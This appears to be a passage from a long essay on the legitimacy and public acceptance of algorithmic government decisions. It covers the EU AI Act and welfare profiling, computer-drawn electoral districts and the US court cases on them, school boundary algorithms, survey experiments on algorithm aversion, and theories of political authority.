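The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A system similar to Smart Check would probably count as high-risk today, even if a city argued that it only prepared cases for a human to decide. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but not those that profile people, as Smart Check did when it used personal data to score applicants.

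Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Lighthouse Reports notes that the systems must also be registered with the European Commission. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system, and must tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

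These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to private life and EU data-protection law apply in the meantime, so people can still challenge a system on the grounds that defeated SyRI.

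Amsterdam had already met many of the Act's requirements voluntarily. It had tested Smart Check for bias, assessed its effects on human rights, kept people in charge of decisions and listed the model in a public register. The Act would make it much harder for another government to repeat SyRI's secrecy, but it would not necessarily have stopped Smart Check. It also gives benefit recipients no veto, and its safeguards may not win them over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study of claimants in which even a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly.

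Amnesty International wants to go further than the Act. It has called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and for public bodies to stop using them now (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). A ban would resolve the Participation Council's objection to Smart Check, but it would not address the caseworkers' bias.

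## Computer-drawn electoral and school districts

Like Amsterdam, several American researchers in the 1960s hoped that an algorithm would be fairer than people. They wanted to prevent politicians from drawing electoral districts to favour their own party, as they often do (gerrymandering). Steingart's *Law, computing and redistricting in the 1960s* quotes the economist William Vickrey, who wrote in 1961 that ending gerrymandering seemed to require "an automatic and impersonal procedure".

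The following year the US Supreme Court ruled in *Baker v. Carr* that federal courts could hear complaints about districts with very unequal populations. James Weaver, an engineer in Delaware, lived in a district with 35 times as many people as the state's smallest farming district. He thought a computer could draw districts that were "blind to politics" if it had no information about party affiliation.

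### How a computer drew Sussex County's districts

Weaver and Hess, in *A Procedure for Nonpartisan Districting* (1963), started from three principles: districts should have equal populations, be in one piece and be compact. They borrowed their measure of compactness from physics, where it describes how far a body's weight lies from its centre:

score = Σ population × distance²

The score is the sum, over every small census area, of the area's population times the square of its distance from the population centre of its district. A lower score is better. An area of 700 people adds 700 to the score if it is one mile from the centre, and 6,300 if it is three miles away.

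Their method for dividing Sussex County, Delaware, into six districts had four steps:

1. Treat everyone in a census area as living at its centre, and guess where the centres of the six districts should be.
2. Assign the areas to those centres so that the score is as low as possible and the districts have exactly equal populations. A program for this already existed, because companies faced the same problem when they assigned customers' orders to warehouses at the lowest freight cost.
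3. Exact equality usually means splitting a few areas between districts. Give each of these to the district that has most of its people.
4. Find the true population centre of each new district, use these centres as the next guesses, and repeat until the districts stop changing.

The county had 73,195 people, so the average district would have 12,199. The first round gave a score of 143,774, and one district was 5% away from the average. The second round lowered the score to 133,923 and the largest deviation to 1%. The third was slightly worse on both counts and the fourth changed nothing, so Weaver and Hess preferred the second map. They started again from about twenty sets of guesses without finding a better map, but noted that one might still exist. They expected programs that could find the best map to be available "within one or two years".

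*Nonpartisan Political Redistricting by Computer* (Hess, Weaver and colleagues, 1965) describes its method as a heuristic, a procedure that tends to find good answers but doesn't guarantee the best one.

### What legislators wanted from computers

Weaver, Hess and their colleagues drew maps for Delaware's legislature and consulted for several other states, but Steingart judges that early attempts to have computers draw districts mostly failed. An advisory council to New York's legislature hired a programmer and concluded in 1965 that human judgement still handled some of the problems better than machines.

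Harrison Stevens, a computer researcher and member of the Massachusetts legislature, told its districting committee that computers could keep every district within 1% of the average population, and that very different maps would all meet that standard. From then on the committee considered only plans within 1%, but the plans it considered were the least compact ones. Stevens concluded that gerrymandering still "had plenty of room in which to operate".

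Equal population had become a proxy for fairness, and computers made it easy to gerrymander districts while keeping their populations equal. In 1969 Justice John Harlan warned that a computer could produce countless maps with equal populations and very different political effects. Weaver said in the 1980s that both parties had learned to use computers to gerrymander "to their heart's content".

### Twenty-five precincts

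Even a legislature that wanted a neutral map would have to decide what "neutral" meant. Consider a hypothetical state with 25 precincts of equal population, arranged in five rows and five columns. Party B wins the ten precincts in the two western columns, and party A wins the other fifteen. The state needs five districts of five precincts each.

If each row is a district, A wins every district by three precincts to two and takes all five seats. If each column is a district, A wins three seats and B two. Under the map below, B wins three seats with only 40% of the precincts. Each number is a precinct's district, and the top line shows which party wins the precincts in each column.

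| B | B | A | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

B wins districts 1, 2 and 3 by three precincts to two. A wins district 4 by five to zero and district 5 by four to one, which means many of A's votes there make no difference.

With one unit of population per precinct and distances measured in precinct widths, the row and column maps both have a Weaver and Hess score of 50. The score therefore gives no reason to choose one over the other. The map that gives B a majority is more compact than either, at 30.8. The most compact map possible scores 20. It has a cross-shaped district in the middle and, in each corner, a block of four precincts with a fifth attached. A wins three seats and B wins two under that map.

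Now suppose that a racial minority makes up most of the population in the second column from the west, and hardly anyone elsewhere.

| Map | Seats (A–B) | Compactness score (lower is better) | Districts won by 3 precincts to 2 | Districts with a minority majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 5–0 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Columns | 3–2 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Map shown above | 2–3 | 30.8 | 3 | 0 |
| Most compact | 3–2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

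A legislature that wanted close contests would choose the rows, even though A would win every seat. One that wanted the minority to be able to elect a representative would choose the columns. One that wanted compact districts would choose the last map. One that wanted seats in proportion to precincts could choose either the columns or the last map.

The most compact map looks like a good compromise here only because of where B's supporters live. If they were spread more evenly, with two B precincts in each of the map's five districts, A would win every seat. The map itself would stay the same, because the compactness score ignores votes.

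Micah Altman's *Is Automation the Answer?* describes automated redistricting as an attempt to "push all decision making to the beginning" of the process. People would still argue over the map, but they would have to do so when the formula is chosen.

### How hard it is to find the best map

There are 4,006 ways to divide the 25 precincts into five connected districts of equal size, so a computer can easily check them all. With 81 precincts and nine districts there are more than 700 trillion. Most states have between 5,000 and 10,000 precincts.

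The Brown Daily Herald's *Algorithms can help in redistricting, scientists say* (2017) quotes the MIT computer scientist Justin Solomon, who calls redistricting a famous example of an NP-hard problem. No known method is guaranteed to find the best answer to such a problem quickly in every large case. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019), in *Recombination*, say that most statewide versions of the problem are probably too hard to solve exactly. Computers can still find very good maps and solve some cases completely.

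The main obstacle is choosing and defining the criteria, not computing power. In the 25-precinct state, anyone can find the best map by each criterion, but people still disagree about which map to use. Some criteria are also hard to turn into a formula. Many states ask map-makers to respect "communities of interest", which Solomon says could mean anything from a minority group to the owners of waterfront property in Florida.

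### Sampling thousands of maps

Many researchers now generate thousands of maps that follow a state's rules, rather than looking for the best map, and check whether the legislature's map is an outlier among them. If nearly all the sampled maps give a party six or seven seats and the legislature's map gives it ten, the state's rules and where voters live don't explain the difference.

DeFord and colleagues developed a widely used method for drawing the sample, ReCom (short for "recombination"). It starts from any valid map and changes two districts at a time. In the 25-precinct state, it might merge the second and third columns into one area of ten precincts. It then links those precincts at random into a tree, with nine links that connect all ten without forming a loop. It cuts one link that leaves five precincts on each side, and the two pieces become new districts. If no link divides the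 population evenly enough, the algorithm draws another tree, as *The (homological) persistence of gerrymandering* (2020) explains.

Repeating the ReCom step many times produces a large and varied collection of maps. Older methods moved one precinct at a time and took far longer to reach very different maps. DeFord and colleagues found that tens of thousands of ReCom steps were enough to pass many tests of quality. Running that many steps takes between a few hours and a few days on an ordinary laptop.

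The sample still reflects choices about what a typical map is. *Spanning Tree Methods for Sampling Graph Partitions* (Cannon, Duchin and colleagues, 2022) modifies ReCom so that the chance of drawing a map is exactly proportional to the product of the number of possible trees in each district. The original version does this approximately. A straight line of five precincts has one possible tree, while a block of four with a fifth attached has four. The column map therefore has a weight of 1 and the most compact map has a weight of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 1 = 256, so the algorithm would draw the compact map 256 times as often.

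That suits a state whose law requires compact districts. Other sampling choices also matter. *Redistricting for Proportionality* (2023) sampled 100,000 maps without prioritizing keeping counties whole, so its sample would be a poor guide in a state that requires it.

Sampling has been easier to fit into public decisions than optimisation because it can test a map that people drew for many different reasons. *Compact Redistricting Plans Have Many Spanning Trees* (2021) reports that redistricting commissions in Michigan and Wisconsin planned to use the sampling method ReCom to evaluate maps, not to choose them.

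### How the Supreme Court treated the evidence

According to DeFord and colleagues, challengers successfully used outlier evidence against partisan gerrymanders in federal district courts or state supreme courts in Pennsylvania, North Carolina, Michigan, Wisconsin and Ohio.

The US Supreme Court then heard *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), which included a challenge to a North Carolina map that legislators had designed to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats. One expert had generated 3,000 maps using the state's criteria other than partisan advantage. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in her dissent that every one would have elected at least one more Democrat.

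The court ruled five to four that federal courts could not decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. It held that judges had no legal standard for deciding how far a map could depart from the simulated ones before it became unlawful. The majority did not reject the simulations as bad mathematics, but they can't supply that standard even when they show that a map is very unusual. State courts can still find one in their own constitutions.

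In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), it was the state that relied on simulations. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act requires that members of a racial minority have no less opportunity than other voters to elect representatives of their choice. Alabama wanted courts to compare its map with the average or median number of majority-minority districts in millions of maps drawn without regard to race. The Court, again by five to four, refused to make this the test. It read Section 2 as concerned with a map's effects, so challengers could consider race when showing that another majority-minority district was possible.

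In the 25-precinct state, if most race-blind maps split the minority in the second column, a map that split it would look normal under Alabama's test. Under the Court's test, challengers could still point to the column map and ask why the minority should go without a district.

### Louisiana v. Callais

Three years later the Court moved much closer to Alabama's position. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and the state's 2022 map had one majority-Black district out of six. After a federal judge found that this probably violated Section 2, the legislature drew a map with two. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new map 6–3 as a racial gerrymander, holding that Section 2 had not required the second majority-Black district.

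Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion describes a state's choices as the settings of an algorithm. The state sets the number of districts and the permitted range of populations, then prioritizes any other lawful criteria it chooses, such as compactness, protecting incumbents or helping a party. Minority voters are entitled to the chance of winning that results from those criteria, and to "nothing less and nothing more". In effect, the result of optimizing for the state's goals within its constraints becomes the standard of equal opportunity, as long as race was not one of those goals.

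The ruling also changed what challengers must prove. They can no longer use race as a criterion when they draw an alternative map. The alternative must also meet all of the state's lawful goals, including political ones, as well as the state's own map does. The majority thought this reasonable because experts can now generate thousands or even millions of maps, so a challenger can easily find a suitable one if one exists.

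Often no map can meet the state's partisan goal and also give the minority a majority in a district. Suppose the 25-precinct state says its goal is for party A to win all five seats. Every district must then contain exactly two B precincts. The minority lives in five B precincts, so it can hold at most two of the five precincts in any district. A challenger could generate every possible map and still lose, because none would meet both conditions.

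Kagan made the same objection in her dissent, using an imaginary circular district that is 90% Black and votes Democratic. A legislature cuts it into six slices and attaches each to a different white, Republican district. If the state says it wanted six safe Republican seats, no alternative map can meet that goal and keep the Black district.

The majority answered that *Rucho* leaves states free to seek partisan advantage, and that challengers must separate race from politics. It still allowed courts to infer that race was the motive if a state's own criteria yield many maps with majority-minority districts and the state has no legitimate reason for rejecting them all. But a state with a sufficiently partisan goal will seldom meet those conditions.

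Three Tulane University professors, Mislove, Fauci and Mattei (2025), had told the Court that algorithms balancing several criteria could produce a lawful map for Louisiana that remedied any violation of Section 2. Under the new test, such a map would also have to protect the incumbents the state wanted to keep. The majority faulted the original challengers' maps partly because one would have put Republican representative Julia Letlow in a mainly Democratic district.

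A month after the ruling, Louisiana's legislature passed a map that eliminated a majority-Black district and gave Republicans another seat (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). An election-law scholar says in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) that the 2026 midterm results may have softened the ruling's immediate political effect, but not its long-term consequences for minority representation.

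Simulations may now matter more in these cases, but with a different baseline. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, responded to *Callais* by comparing Alabama's disputed maps with 100,000 race-neutral ones, much as Alabama had wanted courts to do in 2023. The center acknowledges that the choice of baseline "can drive the conclusion". Kenny, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use two baselines to study the ruling's effects on minority representation. In one, states draw districts without regard to race or party, and in the other both parties gerrymander as aggressively as they can.

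### What voters have decided

Legislators ignored most of the early computer-drawn maps, and judges decided how much weight to give the later simulations. Voters had little say in either, and there is little direct evidence of what they think of computer-drawn districts.

Weaver and Hess mention a referendum in Oklahoma in which voters rejected, by two to one, a districting proposal based on a statistical formula for equal population. The voters may have disliked the formula, but they may equally have disliked how it would have redistributed seats between town and country.

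Some people do want a computer to draw electoral districts. In *Get rid of gerrymandering*, a petition on the White House website, W.S. (2011) asked the government to require the "shortest splitline" algorithm. The algorithm divides a state with the shortest straight line that splits its population in the right proportion, then divides each part in the same way until there are enough districts. W.S. argued that the rule produces a single map, that anybody can check it and that it uses no information about race or politics. These claims are true, but the rule would also cut through towns and minority neighbourhoods, and one petition is little evidence of what the wider public wants.

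The largest recent vote on redistricting, on California's Proposition 50 in November 2025, did not concern an algorithm. Earlier that year, Texas Republicans had redrawn their state's congressional map in the hope of gaining five seats. California's Democratic leaders responded with Proposition 50, which replaced the map drawn by the state's independent citizens' commission with one designed to gain Democrats up to five seats. Voters approved it by nearly two to one. The new map will last until the commission draws another after the 2030 census.

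The California vote is evidence about neutral procedures, which Vickrey hoped computers would provide, but not about computers themselves, because people drew both maps. Californians had created the commission by popular vote and then voted to suspend its map. Supporters defended the suspension as a temporary reply to Texas. A map can be fair to the parties within one state, but those voters may still see the national result as unfair if other states gerrymander.

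### Redrawing school boundaries

Weaver and Hess suggested that their program could also help growing communities draw school districts. Most American school districts use attendance boundaries to assign each address to a school, so segregated neighbourhoods tend to produce segregated schools.

In *Redrawing Attendance Boundaries to Promote Racial and Ethnic Diversity in Elementary Schools* (2023), Nabeel Gillani and colleagues simulated new boundaries for 98 US school districts that together have more than three million elementary pupils. Their algorithm minimised segregation between white pupils and others while limiting changes to travel times and school sizes. Segregation fell by 14% in the median district, and travel times fell slightly. About one pupil in five would have had to change schools.

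That is a lot of disruption for a fall of 14%. Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each, with 80 white pupils at one and 20 at the other. Their dissimilarity index, a common measure that runs from 0 (the same mix at every school) to 1 (complete segregation), is 0.6. Swapping four white pupils at the first school for four non-white pupils at the second would reduce it to 0.52, a fall of 13%, and would move only 4% of pupils. But redrawing a boundary moves every pupil on a street, including those whose move does nothing for integration.

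A slightly shorter average journey would not make up for reassigning a family's children to another school if the family had chosen its home for the original one. The Boston families who faced new start times could at least have kept their schools, teachers and friends.

Gillani has since worked on ways for parents to examine proposed boundaries. *BoundarEase* (2025), by Overney, Moe, Chang and Gillani, describes a website developed with a district of nearly 150,000 pupils. Community members told the researchers that existing consultations encouraged people to think about their own families and gave them too little information about the effects on others. Twelve people then tried the website, and it prompted some to consider how a change would affect other families. This is encouraging, but the test was small and had no effect on where anyone went to school.

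The community-driven framework mentioned alongside San Francisco's school zones came closer to a real decision. Its designers applied it to a district's plans for rezoning more than 50,000 pupils, and gave families a say in the formula by using community surveys to help set the weights in the objective function. The project was still in progress when they described it.

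## What surveys and experiments show about accepting algorithmic decisions

When officials use a survey to set the weights in a formula, respondents who will never be subject to the formula can easily outnumber those who will. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three experiments on this problem in welfare decisions, with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain, some of whom were receiving benefits.

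### Faster decisions with more mistakes

In the first experiment, 987 Americans, a fifth of them on welfare, considered an application for benefits that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide. An AI program would decide it one to six weeks sooner but would make 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. Participants rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

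The second experiment offered British participants similar choices about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, with a normal wait of four weeks. In the third, Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. All three experiments produced nearly the same exchange rate: participants would accept about 5% more wrongful rejections if the wait was a quarter shorter. In the third experiment, where public servants wrongly rejected 30% of applications, that meant a rise to 31.5%. (In the first two, participants could also have read "5% more" as five more rejections per hundred applications, which would be a larger increase.)

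People on benefits were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the first experiment and 5.7 in the second. In the third, halving the wait made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program, and claimants only 11 points more likely. Raising wrongful rejections by half made non-claimants 64 points less likely to choose it, and claimants 58 points less likely. Claimants therefore gave speed much less weight than non-claimants did, and errors slightly less. This doesn't support the idea that claimants were less willing to accept AI because they had more to fear from a wrongful rejection.

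Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise. The experiment varied only speed and errors, so it can't show what those priorities are. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, worried about privacy and about officials' distrust of applicants, and faster decisions would improve neither.

### Guessing what claimants want

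Some participants had to answer as they thought the other group would. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points, about the size of the real gap between the groups, so they had in effect assumed that claimants thought as they did. American claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

The British experiment included roughly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants, and paid participants 3p for every guess within five points of the other group's average. Claimants' guesses were now off by less than a point on average, but non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points. Knowing a claimant, or having once received other benefits, made no detectable difference. The payment was small, so a larger one might have made guesses more accurate.

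These errors matter because an average mostly reflects the larger group. Suppose non-claimants give an AI program 50 points, claimants give it 44, and a fifth of the population are claimants. The average is 48.8, which is 1.2 points from the non-claimants' score and 4.8 from the claimants'. An official who notices this and tries to imagine what claimants want may just reproduce the non-claimants' view.

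Half of the British participants also learned that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their willingness to let AI decide. The Max Planck Society's summary describes a slight increase in trust, but the published figures on people's preferences don't support that. Perhaps the right to appeal does little to reassure people who need the money now. England's exam regulator had also relied on appeals to make its calculated grades acceptable, and failed.

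### How much people mind that it is an algorithm

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines algorithm aversion as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. In a milder form, people prefer humans when there is no clear evidence about which performs better. In the British experiment, participants leaned only slightly towards the human, with an average answer of 45.4, when the AI program was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant.

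*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) measured how much better an algorithm has to be to overcome this preference. The study used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features to measure how much each affects people's choices. About 9,000 American adults each compared ten pairs of decision-makers. Some chose who should decide which defendants to hold in jail before trial, and others chose who should decide on bank loans.

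For the jail decisions, respondents saw the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the shares of low-risk white and minority defendants whom the decision-maker wrongly held. The table shows how much each difference raised a decision-maker's chance of being chosen.

| Difference | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Crime rate 10 points lower | 11 |
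| Minority defendants wrongly held: 10 points lower | 8 |
| White defendants wrongly held: 10 points lower | 6 |
| Gap between the two groups 10 points smaller | 2 |
| A judge instead of an algorithm | 7.6 |

A majority would have chosen an algorithm over an otherwise identical judge if the algorithm's crime rate were eight points lower. For loans, people preferred a human manager by 4.3 points, and a default rate one point lower was enough to offset that preference.

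The crime rate affected opinion most, but the ranking of the measures partly reflects how Bansak and Paulson set up the choice. They acknowledge that the words "crime rate" may have made that measure seem more important. They also split wrongful detention into two numbers, which makes each look less influential than a single overall figure would.

Much of the preference for humans came from people who thought humans performed better. About 40% of respondents in the jail scenario believed that judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime low in the real world, and they chose the judge 63% of the time. The third who believed the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time. These people seem to have carried their beliefs into the experiment, although the figures they were shown were supposed to settle which performed better. Republicans favoured the judge by 12.7 points and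 Democrats by 4.5.

### Supporting fairness until it costs something

When Bansak and Paulson asked directly about priorities, 26% of respondents in the jail scenario put equal treatment of the two groups first, and 20% put a low rate of wrongful detention first. But the gap between groups had the least influence on the respondents' actual choices. They valued closing a gap of 20 percentage points about as much as reducing wrongful detention by three percentage points in both groups.

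Respondents may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or they may have given the answer they thought was expected. The arithmetic may also have put them off, since they had to calculate the gap themselves by subtracting one rate from the other. But this is less likely because people who spent longer on the survey, and those with degrees, gave the gap no more weight than others did.

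*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms that ignore characteristics such as race with less accurate ones that reduce the difference in results between groups. Support for the less accurate algorithms fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew.

These findings help explain why a consultation on goals, like Boston's, can mislead officials. If people change their priorities when they face a trade-off, officials need to show them the trade-off. However, most respondents were judging risks to other people, and defendants might have ranked the measures differently.

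### When the alternative is a lottery

Public bodies often use algorithms to replace a rule, a queue or a lottery, as well as an official's judgement. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents how a school district should choose which pupils get a tutor when there are too few tutors. One method was an algorithm that would predict which pupils were likely to repeat ninth grade, and each parent compared it with one other method.

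Most parents (81%) thought the algorithm was fairer than a lottery. Much smaller majorities, between 54% and 61%, thought it was fairer than a counsellor's judgement, requests from parents, or a simple rule based on income and test scores.

Nearly all the parents wanted tutors to go to the pupils who needed them most, but they disagreed about who could identify those pupils. Parents who preferred the algorithm liked that it had no personal feelings about a child, while others saw this as its main fault, and one of them wrote that the model "doesn't SEE what's going on. A person does." Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those with a high-school education or less. The difference surprised Johnson and Zhang, because earlier research suggested that schools respond more readily to requests from better-off parents.

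They then told all the parents that the algorithm had turned out to be biased. It had no records from other districts, so it rated pupils who had moved often as having little need and never recommended a tutor for them. Many of these pupils came from poorer families. Before this news, 63% of parents thought the algorithm was the fairer method. Afterwards, 43% still wanted the district to use it.

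Poorer and less educated parents were the most likely to change their minds. Among parents who had first favoured the algorithm, those with a high-school education or less were about ten percentage points more likely to turn against it than college graduates. As with welfare claimants, opposition was stronger among people closer to the harm than in the sample as a whole. However, the parents heard about the algorithm's bias but not about the biases of counsellors or of a system that rewards parents who ask. The algorithm might have lost less support if they had heard about all three.

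### What fairness meant to San Francisco parents

Many San Francisco parents thought of the school assignment system as a lottery. Given the strong dislike of lotteries, some of their hostility may have been towards leaving a child's school to chance rather than towards computers.

Parents in the San Francisco school district disagreed about how fair its school assignment process was and about what "fair" meant, according to surveys and in-depth interviews in *Algorithmic School Assignment, Neoliberalism, and the Meaning of Fairness*, a paper presented in August 2026. Their views varied with race, class and where they lived. For instance, one family might think it fair that everybody can apply to every school, while another might think no process is fair as long as some neighbourhoods have worse schools.

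The paper finds that letting parents rank schools, a form of procedural justice, helps them accept the result. A family assigned to its third choice may be disappointed, but it put that school on its list. Boston families had no comparable say in their schools' start times.

But the paper points out that parents may see an assignment as fair when it isn't. When they concentrate on their rankings, they may pay less attention to the inequality among the schools they have to rank.

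### The purpose of the decision and the role of humans

People also care about what an algorithm is for. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) reports experiments in a national American survey in which citizens were more willing to accept algorithms in decisions meant to help people than in decisions meant to sanction them. This supports Hans de Zwart's suggestion that Amsterdam should have used an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such an algorithm might have met less resistance, even with the same records and much of the same mathematics, because it would have led to offers of money instead of investigations.

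Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, examined three kinds of perceived legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens have a say, throughput legitimacy on how well the process works, and output legitimacy on its results. The review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* reports their finding that people tend to see an automated system as illegitimate when it is the only decision-maker. Keeping an official in charge may therefore be necessary for acceptance, but it was not enough to gain the support of Amsterdam's Participation Council.

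There is less evidence about the effect of explanations. None of the studies by Dong and colleagues, Bansak and Paulson, or Johnson and Zhang varied how well an algorithm's decision was explained while holding everything else constant.

### From a survey answer to a real decision

Most of these participants judged imaginary systems, and incorrect decisions did not affect them. Margalit and Raviv created a more realistic setting by hiring more than 1,500 American workers for short online jobs. An algorithm or a human manager assigned each worker either a $3 task or a less attractive $1 task. The tasks also exposed workers to good news about AI, bad news about AI or news about fashion.

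Having an algorithm as a boss affected how the workers did their jobs, but not whether they supported AI in public decisions. The news did change their opinions, even when it contradicted their earlier views, and the effect was still there several days later. This suggests that people don't automatically turn against government algorithms after a bad result from one. But losing $2 is a much smaller grievance than losing a benefit. The workers also gave their opinions on AI in public policy generally, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have accepted another bad result for themselves.

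News can also increase support for algorithmic decisions. In *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, respondents who read about an apparently successful use of an algorithm were more likely to support it. Opinion measured before a system is introduced may therefore change quickly once newspapers report the system's first successes or mistakes.

A real campaign can differ greatly from a survey. Bansak and Paulson recount that in 2020 California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Opponents spent about $10 million on a campaign that called the algorithms discriminatory. Yet in Bansak and Paulson's experiment two years later, differences between racial groups had little effect on people's choices. The experiment made respondents weigh fairness against crime, while campaigners could talk about fairness alone. The vote also decided the future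 of cash bail, so it did not measure only what people thought of the algorithm.

The dates and places of the research also matter. Johnson and Zhang surveyed parents in 2021, and Bansak and Paulson collected responses in mid-2022, both before ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. None of the empirical studies selected for the review of the EU's AI Act included EU citizens, so their results may not reflect opinion in Amsterdam.

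### Algorithms, results or having no say

A general dislike of algorithms is too weak to explain the rejections in Boston or England. In the experiments, it lowered acceptance by a few percentage points, and better performance could outweigh it. Many parents preferred an algorithm to the method their schools might otherwise use.

Results had much larger effects. Error rates influenced choices more than speed or the identity of the decision-maker did. Similarly, in San Francisco's survey of families who had lived with new school start times, satisfaction depended most on whether they got the time they wanted. People more directly exposed to the harm also reacted more strongly than the average respondent, but welfare claimants were not interested in speed, which suggests that they may judge a system by results its designers did not measure.

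It is harder to tell how much people mind having no say. Sunstein and Gaffe list a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion, and San Francisco parents accepted assignments more readily because they had ranked the schools. The best evidence is the Indonesian experiment, in which villagers complained far less when residents had chosen who received money. But letting residents choose also changed who received it. An experiment could separate the effect of taking part from the effect of the result by giving every family the same timetable and varying only whether they had helped to choose it.

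## Whether rejection shows that a policy lacked legitimacy

The people who signed the petition against Boston's new start times asked the district to use its power differently, which isn't the same as denying that it had the power. By contrast, the groups that sued over SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, argued that the state had no right to use the system at all.

In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch describes how the philosopher David Estlund distinguishes legitimacy from authority. A state has legitimacy if the way it produced its commands makes it permissible to enforce them, and it has authority if its commands create moral duties. Both are compatible with protest. For example, a parent can accept that the district may open a school at 7:15, get her child there on time and still campaign for an 8:30 start.

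Whether rejection counts against a policy's legitimacy depends on what makes a policy legitimate. Philosophers have proposed good results, fair procedures and reasons that people can check.

### Good results

The argument from results has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public bodies have power so that they can solve problems that people can't solve alone.
2. A policy is legitimate if it does this better than the alternatives.
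3. A policy can do this and still be unpopular.
4. Therefore, an unpopular policy can be legitimate.

School start times fit the first premise well, because no family can organise a bus network. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf calls this justification output legitimacy, or "government for the people", and contrasts it with input legitimacy, "government by the people". But in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), he denies that doing well on one can fully make up for failing on the other. He also argues that a policy needs a stronger justification if it harms interests people care about deeply than if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Boston's new bus routes saved money without changing anybody's working day, while its new start times would have changed the working days of thousands of people. By Scharpf's reasoning, the start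 times needed much more democratic support than the routes, even if both were equally efficient.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more exact theory, the service conception of authority. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three conditions:

- People must act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they try to follow the authority than if they don't.
- The matter must be one where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
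- The authority must base its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons people already have.

Consent plays almost no role in this theory. It can decide marginal cases, but it generally can't justify an authority that fails the three conditions.

Boston's school district probably met the first two conditions. Families do better when one body coordinates school hours than when each school picks its own, and a school's opening time isn't a personal choice like a career or a marriage. The third condition is harder to meet because officials hadn't found out how much earlier dismissals would burden families. Even if they deliberately ranked disruption below other goals, they can hardly have weighed that burden. The timetable's legitimacy is therefore open to doubt even under a theory that largely ignores consent. If Raz is right, the protests mattered because they brought out reasons the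 district had missed, and they would have mattered just as much with far fewer signatures.

Kirby asks whether Raz needs a fourth condition, that people reliably believe the authority meets the other three. Raz wrote in 2006 that authorities "must be knowable" to exist, which suggests that he does. In that case, parents who sincerely disbelieved in the district's authority would not be subject to it, and rejection would come close to proving illegitimacy. Other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite, and Kirby concludes that Raz must choose between the two positions. The fourth condition seems too strong for a school timetable, because the district would then have authority only over parents who trusted it.

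A common objection to Raz's theory of authority is that it justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses a version by Scott Hershovitz, who argues that the theory can't deny legitimacy to a rational, expert dictator. Other critics think a government needs some special bond with the people it rules to be legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or community membership could create one.

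### A fair procedure

Estlund's best-known argument concerns rule by experts, or epistocracy. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, reconstructs the case for it roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising good decisions.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people make them.
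4. Therefore, legitimacy is more likely if power goes to the people who know best.

If experts should rule because they know better, the same argument would support imposing an algorithm's optimal timetable. Estlund accepts that some people may know better but denies that this gives them a right to rule. A dietitian may know best what a family should eat without having any right to plan its meals. Estlund holds that those with public power must be able to justify it to the people under it, in terms those people can understand and could not reasonably reject.

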